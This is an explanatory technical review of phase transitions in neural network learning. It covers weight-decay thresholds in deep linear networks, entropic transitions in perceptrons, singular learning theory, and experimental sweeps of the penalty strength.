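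Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the error changes both sides of the balance condition equally. Only the penalty changes the difference between them, shrinking it as e^(−4βt), where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. (Ladewig and colleagues print the exponent as −2βt, but their equations of motion give −4βt.) At β = 0.05, the difference falls by a factor of e every 5 units of time.

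### One potential per feature

Ladewig and colleagues also assume that the covariances are aligned, meaning that the input directions of the features are uncorrelated with each other. The best W then uses the same directions as the data, and only its singular values remain to be found. If feature j has size σⱼ in every layer, its learned strength is sⱼ = σⱼⁿ. Apart from the total variance of the targets, the loss is a sum over features of

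Lⱼ(σⱼ) = κⱼσⱼ²ⁿ − 2ηⱼσⱼⁿ + nβσⱼ²,

where κⱼ is the variance of the inputs along the feature's input direction. With κⱼ = 1 this is the one-feature potential. No term contains two different features, so each σⱼ is an order parameter with its own transition. The number of non-zero σⱼ is the rank of W, and it counts the features that the network has learned.

Even without the alignment assumption, the smallest penalty for producing a given W is the sum of the one-feature penalties nβs^(2/n) over its singular values s. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) uses this fact. The sum is convex in W for n = 2 and creates no extra minima, but for n ≥ 3 it is not convex, and minima of different rank can coexist.

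### Where each feature disappears

For three or more matrices, the equal-loss point of feature j is

β*ⱼ = [ηⱼ^(2−2/n) / κⱼ^(1−2/n)] × (n − 2)^(1−2/n) / (n − 1)^(2−2/n),

and its limit of stability is

[ηⱼ^(2−2/n) / κⱼ^(1−2/n)] × n(n − 2)^(1−2/n) / (2n − 2)^(2−2/n).

The second value is n/4^(1−1/n) times the first. This ratio depends only on depth: it is 1.19 for three matrices and 2.87 for ten. The main example of Ladewig and colleagues has three features with strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3 and input variance 1. With three matrices, the formulas give:

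| Strength η | Equal-loss point | Limit of stability | Rise in error at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.441 | 0.677 |
| 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.213 | 0.227 |
| 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.068 |

The best solution therefore has rank 3 below β = 0.080, rank 2 up to 0.179, rank 1 up to 0.371 and rank 0 above that. If β were raised slowly without noise, the features would disappear in the same order, but each would last until its nonzero solution became unstable. With two matrices, the thresholds would be 0.3, 0.55 and 0.95, and each feature would shrink continuously to zero.

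Strong features survive a larger penalty coefficient β because the error reduction from learning a feature grows faster with its strength than the penalty does. Learning a feature in full reduces the error by η² and, with three matrices, adds a penalty of 3βη^(2/3). A feature half as strong reduces the error by a quarter as much but adds 63 per cent of the penalty. Weak features also shrink more before they disappear. With input variance 1, Ersoy and Wiesner write the condition for the learned strength as s = η − βs^(2/n−1), so the shortfall grows as s gets smaller. At β = 0.05, the three features lose about 5, 12 and 28 per cent of their strength.

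Depth spreads the equal-loss points apart. The strongest feature here is 3.2 times as strong as the weakest, and its equal-loss point is 3.2 times as high with two matrices, 4.7 times with three and about 10 times in a very deep network. But depth also widens the metastable ranges. With ten matrices, the limit of stability of the 0.55 feature is above the equal-loss point of the 0.95 feature, so a run could retain both features at a β where the trivial solution has the lowest loss.

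The rank changes by exactly one at each transition only if no two features share a threshold. Chen and colleagues, whose proofs allow repeated singular values, note that a target matrix for sorting examples into K classes typically has K equal singular values. If the inputs have equal variance in all directions, the theory then predicts that all K features disappear in a single jump. A sweep can therefore show fewer jumps than there are features.

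### Which solutions are minima

At β = 0.05 each of the three potentials has a minimum at zero, a barrier top and a learned minimum. Choosing one of these three points for each feature gives 27 kinds of point where the gradient is zero. Only four are minima of the full loss, one for each rank, and in each the learned features are the strongest ones. The table assumes three outputs with variance 1, as in the simulations by Ladewig and colleagues.

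| Rank | Features learned | Loss at β = 0.05 | Error as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.240 | 2.098 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.55 | 2.034 | 1.795 |
| 3 | all | 2.005 | 1.705 |

A solution that has learned only the 0.55 feature is at the bottom of all three potentials, but it is a saddle of the loss. The potentials don't show the downhill direction because they hold the directions of W fixed. Learning the 0.95 feature from nothing gives only a cubic benefit, which the penalty outweighs, but the network already has a working path through its middle layer. If the first layer also reads a small amount ε of the stronger input direction, and the last layer writes the same amount of the stronger output direction, the benefit is quadratic. The loss changes by 2σ(0.55 − 0.95)ε², where σ is the size of the learned feature. This is negative, so the network can lower its loss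 by exchanging the weaker feature for the stronger one. If the network has learned the 0.95 feature instead, the difference in parentheses is positive and the exchange raises the loss.

The classification by Chen and colleagues covers both these exchange saddles and the barrier tops, for inputs with equal variance in all directions. All of these points have a direction of negative curvature, so gradient descent from random weights almost always avoids them and ends in a minimum, though the theorem doesn't determine which one. Chen and colleagues also treat layers with different penalty strengths. The transitions depend only on the product of the strengths, so β in the formulas becomes their geometric mean. If a hidden layer is narrower than the number of features, its width limits the rank, a case that Ladewig and colleagues exclude by assumption.

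### Curvature at the minima

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along independent directions in weight space. Ladewig and colleagues calculate all of them for input variance 1. For three matrices of size 3 × 3, which have 27 weights in total, their formulas give these numbers of directions:

| Rank of minimum | Curvature 0 | Curvature 2β | Curvature 4β | Curvature set by the data |
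|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 9 |

The flat directions rotate the hidden layers without changing W. The directions with curvature 4β unbalance neighbouring layers, and those with curvature 2β add weights that no learned feature uses. The remaining directions change W without changing its rank, and there is one for each independent way of doing so. We can therefore tell how many features the network has learned by counting the strongly curved directions, provided that β is small enough to separate the groups.

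One of the data-dependent curvatures describes how the loss curves as a single feature changes size. With three matrices it is 6σ⁴ − 2β, which falls to zero at the limit of stability. At the equal-loss point it is still 4β, or 1.48 for the strongest feature, so one can't tell from the local curvature that a better minimum now exists elsewhere. With two matrices, this curvature vanishes at the transition, where the feature's size decays as 1/√t instead of exponentially, the critical slowing down familiar from continuous transitions in physics.

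### Saddles of the error and learning in stages

As β tends to zero, the minimum of rank r tends to the W with the lowest error among matrices of rank at most r. For every r below the full rank, this W corresponds to a saddle of the error without the penalty. With three or more matrices, the saddle has no direction of negative curvature. The error is flat to second order in the directions that would start a new feature, and it falls only at higher order. Even a tiny penalty gives those directions a curvature of 2β and turns the saddle into a minimum. With two matrices, the same directions have a curvature of 2(β − η), where η is the strength of the new feature, so the point remains a saddle until β exceeds η. By then the lower-rank solution is the global minimum, and no minima coexist.

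Ersoy and colleagues instead say that the penalty turns concave regions of the error into saddles. Their account concerns different points on the loss surface, because their saddles are barrier tops. The penalty adds a curvature of 2β in every direction, so a barrier top can exist only where the error's own downward curvature exceeds 2β.

These saddles delay training when there is no penalty, and the strengths of the features determine how long each delay lasts. Suppose every feature starts with the same small size f₀ in three balanced layers, with directions already aligned with the data. While a feature is small, its size grows at rate 2ηf², so it takes about 1/(2ηf₀) to become large. For f₀ = 0.01, the three features appear after about 53, 91 and 167 units of time. The plateaus between these times lie near the saddle values in the last column of the table of minima. Stopping training early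 leaves the network with a low-rank solution, much as a penalty can.

A weak penalty can stop this sequence early. With β = 0.004, the barrier tops of the three features are at sizes of about 0.004, 0.007 and 0.013. A run that starts at 0.01 learns the first two features, but the third shrinks to zero. The run ends in the rank-2 minimum, although the rank-3 minimum has the lower loss up to β = 0.080. Without a penalty, the plateau at rank 2 would have been temporary.

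The order of the features can differ between the two settings. Ladewig and colleagues say that features appear in descending order of η, which holds when all the input variances are equal. For three matrices, however, the threshold in β depends on η⁴/κ, while early growth during training depends only on η. For example, one feature might have η = 0.5 and input variance 1, and another η = 0.55 and input variance 4. The second grows slightly faster from small weights, so training without a penalty would learn it first. But the formulas put its equal-loss point at 0.113, against 0.157 for the first, so a rising penalty would also remove it first.

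### The role of symmetry

A parameter symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the network's output the same, such as rescaling two neighbouring layers by inverse factors. More generally, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers of a linear network leaves W unchanged. The flat directions in the Hessian come from the rotations, which leave the penalty unchanged, and the directions with curvature 4β come from the symmetries that the penalty removes.

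*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) connects such symmetries to the effect of the penalty in a much wider class of models. Suppose the error is the same at a set of weights and at its mirror image. The point halfway between them lies on the mirror and has a smaller squared norm, so a strong enough penalty makes it better than either. Ziyin proves that if the curvature of the error is bounded below, every minimum lies on the mirror once the penalty exceeds some finite strength. In a linear network, flipping the sign of a hidden direction in both adjacent matrices leaves W unchanged. On the corresponding mirror, the weights for that direction are zero and the rank is lower. Swapping two hidden units is another such symmetry, and its mirror consists of networks in which the two units are identical. Linear regression generally has no such mirror, which fits the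 fact that a squared penalty never brings its weights exactly to zero.

This argument explains why a strong penalty produces simpler solutions, even in nonlinear networks, but it does not give the thresholds or determine whether the change is a jump. Linear networks with two and three matrices both have the sign-flip symmetry, yet the two-matrix network loses its features smoothly and the three-matrix network abruptly. Ladewig and colleagues plan to place their results in a broader symmetry framework, following the hypothesis in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) that symmetries underlie the hierarchical structure of deep learning.

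### Dropping the assumptions

The exact results require aligned covariances, plentiful data, noiseless gradient flow and linear activations. Without alignment, the directions of W rotate as β changes, and the loss no longer splits into separate potentials. For two matrices, Ladewig and colleagues still show that learning begins when β falls below the largest η, and that a slight misalignment rotates the directions of W but leaves its singular values unchanged to first order. For deeper networks they rely on numerical examples, which show the same kind of sequence of jumps. They do not expect additional minima but cannot rule out additional saddles.

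Wang and Jacot provide some theory for matrix completion, a case without alignment in which a network must reconstruct a table from some of its entries. They prove that, for small enough penalties, every point where the gradient vanishes is a local minimum or has a direction of negative curvature. Some of the minima can have too high a rank. These minima fit the visible entries but get the missing ones wrong, and their extra units of rank are not real features of the data.

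A finite training set breaks alignment slightly even if the underlying distribution satisfies it, and shifts the measured strengths. Ladewig and colleagues averaged the singular values of networks with two matrices over 1,000 to 100,000 random data sets and found a smeared transition. It is smeared because each data set has its own thresholds, so an average over many runs can look gradual even when each run changes sharply.

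For nonlinear networks they offer only numerical evidence, and they find that the linear description fails at weak penalties. One reason is that the balance condition becomes weaker. For activations such as ReLU, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) proves that neighbouring layers have equal squared norms, counting biases, at any minimum of the regularised loss. Layers with equal norms can still have different singular values, and even different ranks, so the network has no single set of σⱼ to serve as order parameters.

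Noise could let a run leave a metastable minimum, but Ladewig and colleagues expect this to be rare. Their sweeps used random batches of 128 examples, and they take the results to suggest that the transitions tolerate some noise. Noise from random batches differs from heat, which can move a system across a barrier in both directions. Ziyin shows that when the weights are exactly on a mirror, the gradient from each example also lies within the mirror, so the choice of examples cannot push the weights off it. Wang and Jacot prove a related result for matrix completion with three or more matrices and small enough penalties and learning rates. Training on randomly drawn entries can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, but once it is close enough to the lower-rank minimum, the probability of jumping back is zero. Their proof of the downward jump relies on a long run of draws that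 miss some columns of the table, and they warn that the average wait can be "absurdly large".

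## Theories with a temperature: when the number of solutions matters

At zero temperature only the loss matters, but at a positive temperature T the number of solutions matters too. Suppose one solution has the lowest loss and M others have a loss that is higher by Δ. Each of the others is exp(−Δ/T) times as probable as the best one, but together they are more probable than it if Δ < T ln M. With Δ = 0.05 and M = 1,000, that happens above T = 0.0072. The group's entropy is ln M, and its free energy relative to the best solution is Δ − T ln M. When the weights are continuous, the volume of a region of weight space replaces M.

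In a large network, M can grow exponentially with the number of weights, so entropy can compete with the error even when the individual solutions are much worse. Physicists worked out the consequences for single-layer networks around 1990.

### A perceptron with binary weights

A perceptron outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. In the binary version, each of the N weights is either +1 or −1. One such perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second, the student, is trained on these labels to recover the teacher's weights. The control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap R, which is 1 when the student matches the teacher on every weight and 0 when it matches on half of them. The student's generalisation error, the fraction of new inputs it mislabels, is ε = arccos(R)/π.

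Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, presents the simplest version of the theory, following Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992). The student's weights flip at random, and a student that makes k mistakes on the training examples has a probability proportional to exp(−k/T). Both T and α are very large, with a fixed ratio a = α/T. In this limit the error on the training examples equals the generalisation error, and the free energy per weight, divided by T, is

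F(R) = aε(R) − s(R), with s(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)].

The entropy s(R) is the logarithm of the number of students with overlap R, divided by N. It is ln 2 at R = 0, where almost all students are, and zero at R = 1, where there is only the teacher. (Kinzel prints a plus sign before the bracket, but the entropy at R = 1 is zero only with a minus.)

The perfect student has F = 0 and is a local minimum at every positive a. If a small fraction x of its weights flips, the error grows as √x, while the entropy grows only as x ln(1/x), which is smaller. The trivial solution of a deep linear network is always a local minimum for a similar reason, with the penalty in place of the error. Any other minimum must satisfy

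a = π√(1 − R²) artanh R.

The right-hand side has a maximum of 2.08, at R = 0.83. When a is below 2.08, a poor solution coexists with the perfect one, and Kinzel finds that their free energies are equal at a = 1.69. At that point the poor solution has R = 0.58 and mislabels 30 per cent of new inputs. Its error term and its entropy are both about 0.51, so they cancel. A student in equilibrium therefore goes from 30 per cent errors to none as a passes 1.69. A student that starts in the poor solution can stay in it until a reaches 2.08, where its error has fallen to 19 per cent.

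The jump is perfectly sharp only when the number of weights, N, is infinite. For finite N, both states are likely over a range of *a* that shrinks as 1/N.

The jump does not depend on strong noise. In *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, Seung and colleagues found it at all temperatures when the output was a sign. When the output was the weighted sum, they found a jump only at low temperatures, and it led to good rather than perfect generalisation. Their Monte Carlo simulations, which imitate the random flips on a computer, matched the approximate theory quantitatively at high temperatures and qualitatively at low ones.

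### The same perceptron without noise

At T = 0 the student must label every training example correctly. The teacher always does, so the lowest training error is zero for every α and has no kink. There is still a transition, because many other students may also have zero error. The limit T → 0 removes entropy from the free energy but doesn't break ties, and a student drawn at random from the tied solutions will be of the most common kind.

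We can estimate when the ties end by counting. Each new example rules out a fraction ε of the students with overlap R, so the expected number left after αN examples is about

exp(N[s(R) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

At R = 0.7 the entropy is 0.423 and each example rules out 25 per cent of the students, so the bracket reaches zero at α = 0.423/0.292 = 1.45. Students with other overlaps disappear at slightly smaller α. Lyuu and Rivin prove in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that the expected number of wrong students that fit all the examples grows exponentially with N up to α = 1.448 and tends to zero above it. An earlier proof by Baum and Lyuu, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, applied only above α = 2.082.

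The actual transition comes earlier, because a few unusual sets of examples have very many solutions, which inflates the expected number. Györgyi calculated the typical number in 1990 with the replica method, a physics technique that was not rigorous at the time, and predicted a jump to perfect generalisation near α = 1.25. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the prediction in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), with a value of 1.249.

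### When the better solution is out of reach

Above α = 1.249 the examples determine the teacher, but it can still be hard to find. Message passing, one of the best methods, keeps an estimate of each weight and repeatedly corrects all the estimates using the examples. Barbier and colleagues show that it reaches the teacher only when α is at least 1.493. Györgyi had already found this value as the limit of stability of the poor solution, but did not connect it to algorithms. Message passing starts with no information about the teacher and stays with the poor solution until that solution disappears, as in the delay rule.

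Barbier and colleagues left open whether any efficient algorithm can succeed between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four methods that solve the learning problem in practice, at least outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5. The window starts below the transition, where exponentially many students still fit the examples, so having many solutions doesn't guarantee that one is easy to find.

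Learning by random flips, as in Kinzel's model, may require even more examples. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that the perfect student coexists with a metastable spin glass, a disordered state with many separate valleys. They estimated that the spin glass lasts until at least 1.628 examples per weight, and Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, put its end at 1.67. These estimates come from approximate calculations for one type of dynamics, so they are not limits on algorithms in general.

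The gap can be wider for other rules. Barbier and colleagues also studied a teacher that outputs +1 when its weighted sum is far from zero in either direction and −1 otherwise. With the threshold set so that both outputs are equally common, the best possible student goes from random guessing to perfect accuracy at α = 1, the smallest number of examples that could contain enough information. Message passing needs α = 1.566. An ordinary network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately and needed many more examples and iterations than message passing.

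The number of solutions can also be a poor guide to which one an algorithm finds. If the labels are random, so that there is no teacher, solutions exist up to about 0.83 examples per weight. For a symmetric version of this problem, Perkins and Xu, in *Frozen 1-RSB Structure of the Symmetric Ising Perceptron*, prove, under a technical assumption, that a typical solution is isolated, and that reaching any other solution means flipping a fixed fraction of the weights. Yet some algorithms find solutions. Mézard (2023), in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, attributes this to exponentially rare but easy-to-find regions where many solutions lie close together.

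*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves part of this picture. A stable algorithm's answer changes little when the data change slightly. Nearly all solutions are strongly isolated, but if a stable algorithm almost always finds a solution, the probability that this solution is strongly isolated tends to zero. Equilibrium theory weights all solutions of equal error equally, so it would predict a strongly isolated solution.

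These results rely on binary weights, which leave no small steps between solutions. Barbier and colleagues also study a perceptron whose non-zero weights are continuous. Its best possible error falls smoothly as examples are added, and message passing reaches that error at every α. But networks with continuous weights can still have entropic jumps if the length of the weight vector affects the output.

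### Weight decay against entropy

Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser (1999), in *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, studied such networks two decades before the theory of L(β). Their simplest network is a single unit whose output is a smooth S-shaped function of the weighted sum, levelling off at ±1. The student's weights can take any value. Its squared norm per weight is Q, which is 1 for the teacher, and its overlap with the teacher is R. In the limit of strong noise, the free energy per weight divided by T is

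F = aε(Q, R) + bQ − ½ ln(Q − R²).

Here a is again the number of examples per weight divided by T, ε is half the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs on new inputs, and b is the weight-decay strength divided by T. The last term is minus the entropy. The part of the student's weight vector perpendicular to the teacher's has a squared length per weight of Q − R², and the volume available to it grows as the Nth power of its length.

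Without decay, the student grows without limit because the entropy always increases with Q, while the bounded outputs limit the error. Decay stops this growth. With b = 0.001 and no examples, the best Q is 1/(2b) = 500, so the student is about 22 times as long as the teacher.

As examples are added at b = 0.001, a second state appears at a = 12, with a much shorter student and a smaller error. It has the lower free energy from about a = 15, and the long state disappears at a = 21.6. Solving the equations of Ahr and colleagues near the crossing, at a = 15.1, shows what each state gains and loses:

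| | Long student | Short student |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm per weight, Q | 326 | 2.7 |
| Generalisation error ε | 0.176 | 0.046 |
| Error term | 2.65 | 0.70 |
| Penalty term | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Minus entropy | −1.76 | 0.52 |
| Free energy | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The long student points slightly closer to the teacher's direction than the short one does, at an angle of 19 degrees rather than 21. Its error is still larger because its output is almost always close to +1 or −1, while the teacher's output varies smoothly.

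The short student has both the smaller error and the smaller norm, so it would always be preferred at zero temperature. The long student can be preferred only because of entropy. The change in norm also contradicts the rule that the best solution's norm can't grow as β rises. Ahr and colleagues add up the errors over all examples, so in terms of an average error, adding examples at a fixed decay strength lowers β. This should leave the norm unchanged or increase it, but Q falls by a factor of about 120. Q can fall because adding examples also reduces the influence of the noise, and with it the advantage of the long student's larger volume.

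The transition disappears when b is 0.006 or more. Strong decay keeps even an untrained student fairly short, so the long state changes smoothly into the short one. Ahr and colleagues add that the jump does not occur in a perceptron with a sign output, where length has no effect. They also note that earlier work had not found it for a linear unit, whose error grows quickly if the student is too long.

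They tested the theory with Monte Carlo simulations of a unit with 100 weights at T = 5, where a = 15 corresponds to 75 real examples per weight, or 7,500 in total. Each run had 10,000 steps, and they measured only the second half. Over a range of a, runs that started with a long student settled in a different state from runs that started with a short one, and the errors and lengths agreed with the calculated curves. This is direct evidence of coexisting states and hysteresis under weight decay, although the training was a random search at a high temperature, not gradient descent.

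Networks with more hidden units also have to specialise, meaning each student unit comes to match one teacher unit. With three or more units, this too can happen in a jump, whether the weights are long or short. For a very large number of units and b = 0.0001, unspecialised students with short weights are favoured between a = 22 and a = 88, and specialised students with short weights are favoured above a = 88. The unspecialised state remains a local minimum, so a network could stay in it however many examples it receives.

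### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume more finely. In Bayesian learning from n examples, the posterior probability of weights w is proportional to exp(−nL(w)) times a prior, where L is the average loss per example, without a penalty. The number 1/n therefore plays the part of a temperature. The free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of its total weight in the posterior. For large n, if the best solution in the region has loss L, the free energy is approximately

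F = nL + λ ln n + c.

The constant c includes the effect of the prior, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which is small when the solution is degenerate, that is, when the loss stays almost constant over a large volume around it. A single weight x shows where the logarithm comes from. If the loss near the minimum is kx², the integral of exp(−nkx²) is √(π/(nk)), and minus its logarithm is ½ ln n plus a constant. A curved direction like this one therefore contributes ½ to λ, while a direction in which the loss grows as x⁴ contributes ¼ and a completely flat one contributes nothing. In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of curved directions. Where several flat valleys cross, λ can take other values and F has a further term in ln ln n.

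Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and solution B has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 5, with equal constants. B fits better but has less volume around it. The free energies are equal when the advantage in loss balances the disadvantage in volume:

0.02n = 3 ln n.

The relevant solution is n = 1,042.

| n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62.4 | 71.1 |
| 1,042 | 118.1 | 118.1 |
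| 2,000 | 215.2 | 198.0 |

At 500 examples the posterior favours A by more than 5,000 to 1, although A has the higher loss. The probability of A then falls from 0.88 to 0.12 between about 925 and 1,160 examples. The switch is a smooth crossover, as it must be for a finite network at positive temperature, but switches at larger sample sizes are narrower relative to the sample size.

### Pentagons and hexagons

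Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a small network whose solutions they could calculate. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the toy model in 2022 to study how a network stores more features than it has hidden units. In this version, the network is trained to compress six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden numbers and then reconstruct them. Each input is represented by an arrow in the plane, and in many of the important solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs. A pentagon represents only five, which increases the loss but leaves two weights and one bias (an additive constant) free to vary. The pentagon therefore has three fewer curved directions, and its λ is lower by 1.5.

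With their losses and learning coefficients, n = 445 would make the first two terms of the free energy add up to the same total for both shapes. Chen, Lau and colleagues predict about 600. The difference is due to the prior, a Gaussian with variance 1, which adds half the squared norm of the weights and biases to the free energy. Their values for the lengths of the arrows and the sizes of the biases give a squared norm of 7.2 for the pentagon and 12.8 for the hexagon. At n = 601 the terms are:

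| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| λ | 7 | 8.5 |
| n × loss | 41.3 | 29.0 |
| λ ln n | 44.8 | 54.4 |
| Half the squared norm | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Free energy | 89.7 | 89.7 |

To check the prediction, Chen, Lau and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten data sets at each n and sorted them by shape. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 examples, they could not sort the samples reliably, so the test covers this transition better than the rest of the curve.

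A Gaussian prior of variance 1 corresponds to a penalty strength of β = 1/(2n). In the zero-temperature theory, where only the loss and the penalty count, the values in the same table imply that the two shapes would tie at β* = 0.02055/5.51 = 0.0037, or n = 134. This estimate is rough because it ignores how the penalty distorts the polygons, but it is far from the observed value, so most of the pentagon's advantage comes from its volume rather than its smaller norm.

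The result was different when Chen, Lau and colleagues trained networks with gradient descent, using 1,000 examples in random batches of 20 and starting near a square. The loss had long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and on each plateau the weights were close to one of the solutions in their catalogue. At each drop the estimated λ rose, as it does when the posterior switches with growing n. The estimates of λ for the most degenerate solutions were negative, which is impossible for the true value, but their order was still correct.

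They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the observed transitions, and for those two they could not determine whether it was true. The converse fails. They never saw training move from a pentagon to a hexagon, although at n = 1,000 the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon. They suggest that such a step may be possible but very unlikely, for instance because of a high barrier. The free energy can be used to predict which solution a sampler would eventually end up in, but not how long gradient descent would take to reach it.

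### Why a squared penalty does not count solutions

Norm and volume often favour the same solution, as they do with the pentagon, so they are easy to confuse. But copying a set of weights a thousand times, or extending it into a flat valley of equal norm, would increase the volume without changing ‖w‖². In the network studied by Ahr and colleagues, norm and volume favour different states.

With a fixed prior, the norm's contribution to the free energy stays constant as the number of examples n grows, while the volume's contribution grows as λ ln n. Both become small compared with nL, but the norm's contribution does so faster. In a regularised loss with a fixed β, the penalty is part of the loss per example, so its influence does not shrink as n grows. This is equivalent to using a prior that narrows as more data arrive.

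In the linear network with three 3 × 3 matrices, a small temperature T would help the network keep a learned feature, which may be surprising. This is because the learned rank-1 solution has more equivalent versions than the trivial one. The trivial minimum has 27 curved directions, while the rank-1 minimum has 23 curved and 4 flat ones. At small T, each curved direction adds about ½T ln(1/T) to the free energy, so the rank-1 solution gains an advantage of 2T ln(1/T), which is 0.014 at T = 0.001. For the feature of strength 0.95, whose squared norm just before the jump is 1.83, this advantage moves the point of equal free energy from β = 0.371 to about 0.379.

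Wider hidden layers have more flat directions, so at a given small temperature this shift grows with width. In the noiseless theory, width has no effect on the threshold. Taking T to zero for a fixed network removes the volume term, but the term can remain important at small T if the width grows while T stays fixed.

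## Controlled sweeps of the penalty in small networks

The exact thresholds apply to linear networks, which practitioners rarely use. Experiments are needed to test whether networks with nonlinear units also lose their features in steps. The simplest is to raise β gradually and observe the trained network. Most of the published evidence comes from two 2025 studies by a group at the University of Potsdam. Ladewig and colleagues, from the same group, call those results phenomenological because the sweeps revealed a series of transitions before anyone had derived where the later ones should occur.

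### The annealed sweep

An annealed sweep begins with a network trained at β = 0. The experimenter raises β by a small step, continues training from the current weights until the loss stops improving, records the error and the weights, and then raises β again. The name comes from the slow cooling of metals, but the sweep changes only the penalty.

Each run starts in the minimum the previous run reached, so the sweep tests the delay rule. Testing the Maxwell convention would require training from many different starting weights at each β and keeping only the lowest loss, as Ziyin and Ueda did.

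The runs also have to be long enough to converge. In a direction where the error is flat, only the penalty moves the weights, and their distance from the new position shrinks as e^(−2βt), which is slow when β is small. Training is also slow just beyond a limit of stability, where the slope is nearly zero, so stopping a run early can make a jump appear one or more steps of the sweep too late.

### Gaussian data with one and two targets

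In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner trained networks with one or two hidden layers to predict Gaussian targets from two Gaussian inputs. Each hidden layer had 15 sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The simplest task had one target, and the two inputs and the target all had pairwise correlations of 0.999. The training and test sets had 10,000 examples each.

With one hidden layer, the error rose smoothly to its trivial value as β increased, and the weights moved continuously towards zero. With two hidden layers, both the error and the weights' distance from zero changed abruptly. Plain stochastic gradient descent and the adaptive methods Adam and AdamW gave the same results. The experiments agree with the linear theory, but the abstract of the first version swaps the orders of the two transitions. *Exploring L2-Phase Transitions on Error Landscapes*, a workshop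 version by Ersoy and Wiesner, repeats the mistake.

With two targets, there were two transitions at either depth, and in the deeper network the weights jumped at both. The linear theory predicts one transition per feature, that is, per non-zero singular value of the input–target covariance, but the results also fit one transition per target. Ersoy and Wiesner used a randomly rotated covariance for this task, which will almost always contain two features. If every input instead had the same correlation ρ with every target, all four entries of the covariance would equal ρ, and its only non-zero singular value would be 2ρ. The theory would then predict a single transition despite the two targets. Running both kinds of covariance with the same network would separate the two explanations.

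The positions of the jumps are harder to compare with the theory. A sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so two sigmoid layers shrink a weak signal by a factor of 16. In the linear formulas for three matrices, this shrinkage divides every threshold by 16^(2/3), or about 6.3. The correction holds only while the inputs to the hidden units stay small.

### Curvature along the path

Ersoy and Wiesner also calculated how the error surface curves at each trained network, using two measures from differential geometry. The Gauss–Kronecker curvature is essentially the product of the curvatures in all directions, and the Ricci scalar combines them in pairs. Both measures changed clearly at every transition. Ersoy and Wiesner conclude that the transitions mark boundaries between basins of the error surface, which exist regardless of the penalty.

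A linear chain with two weights, whose error is (η − w₁w₂)², shows why this doesn't follow. At the best solution for a given β below η, the curvature of the error is 4η − 6β in the direction in which both weights grow together, and 2β in the direction in which one grows and the other shrinks. For η = 0.8, the two curvatures reach −1.6 and 1.6 at β = 0.8. They keep these values at larger β because the weights stay at zero. A plot of curvature against β therefore has a sharp corner at the transition, although the error surface is a polynomial with no boundary.

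In the deeper networks the weights jump to a distant point, where the curvature will generally be different. The curvature measures therefore only confirm the abrupt move that the distance from zero already showed. Another weakness of the Gauss–Kronecker values is that the number of eigenvalues in the product can change when a direction becomes flat, because Ersoy and Wiesner left out Hessian eigenvalues below 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the product from vanishing.

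To show that the transitions do not depend on the squared penalty, Ersoy and Wiesner used a different penalty in a variational autoencoder. The encoder of this network turns each input into a Gaussian distribution over two latent numbers, and the decoder turns a sample from that distribution into an output. They trained the network to predict the targets instead of reproducing the inputs. The new penalty was β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the latent distribution is from a standard Gaussian. As β increased, the error rose through transitions like those in the earlier sweeps.

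This is good evidence that the squared norm is not essential. It is weaker evidence for shared boundaries on the error surface, because an autoencoder has different weights and so a different surface. Both experiments use the same data and a penalty that falls when the network loses a feature. A latent number that carries no information adds nothing to the divergence, just as an unused direction adds nothing to the squared norm. That may be enough to make features disappear one at a time.

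### Starting afresh at each β

Ersoy and Wiesner looked for hysteresis by repeating the two-hidden-layer experiments with new random weights at every β. The collapse to the trivial solution then came at a clearly smaller β than in the annealed sweep. Near the transition, some networks reached the accurate solution and others the trivial one.

This supports the prediction that two solutions coexist and that the starting weights determine which one a network reaches. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training, since each had a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data), but that would not explain why annealed networks kept the accurate solution at the same β.

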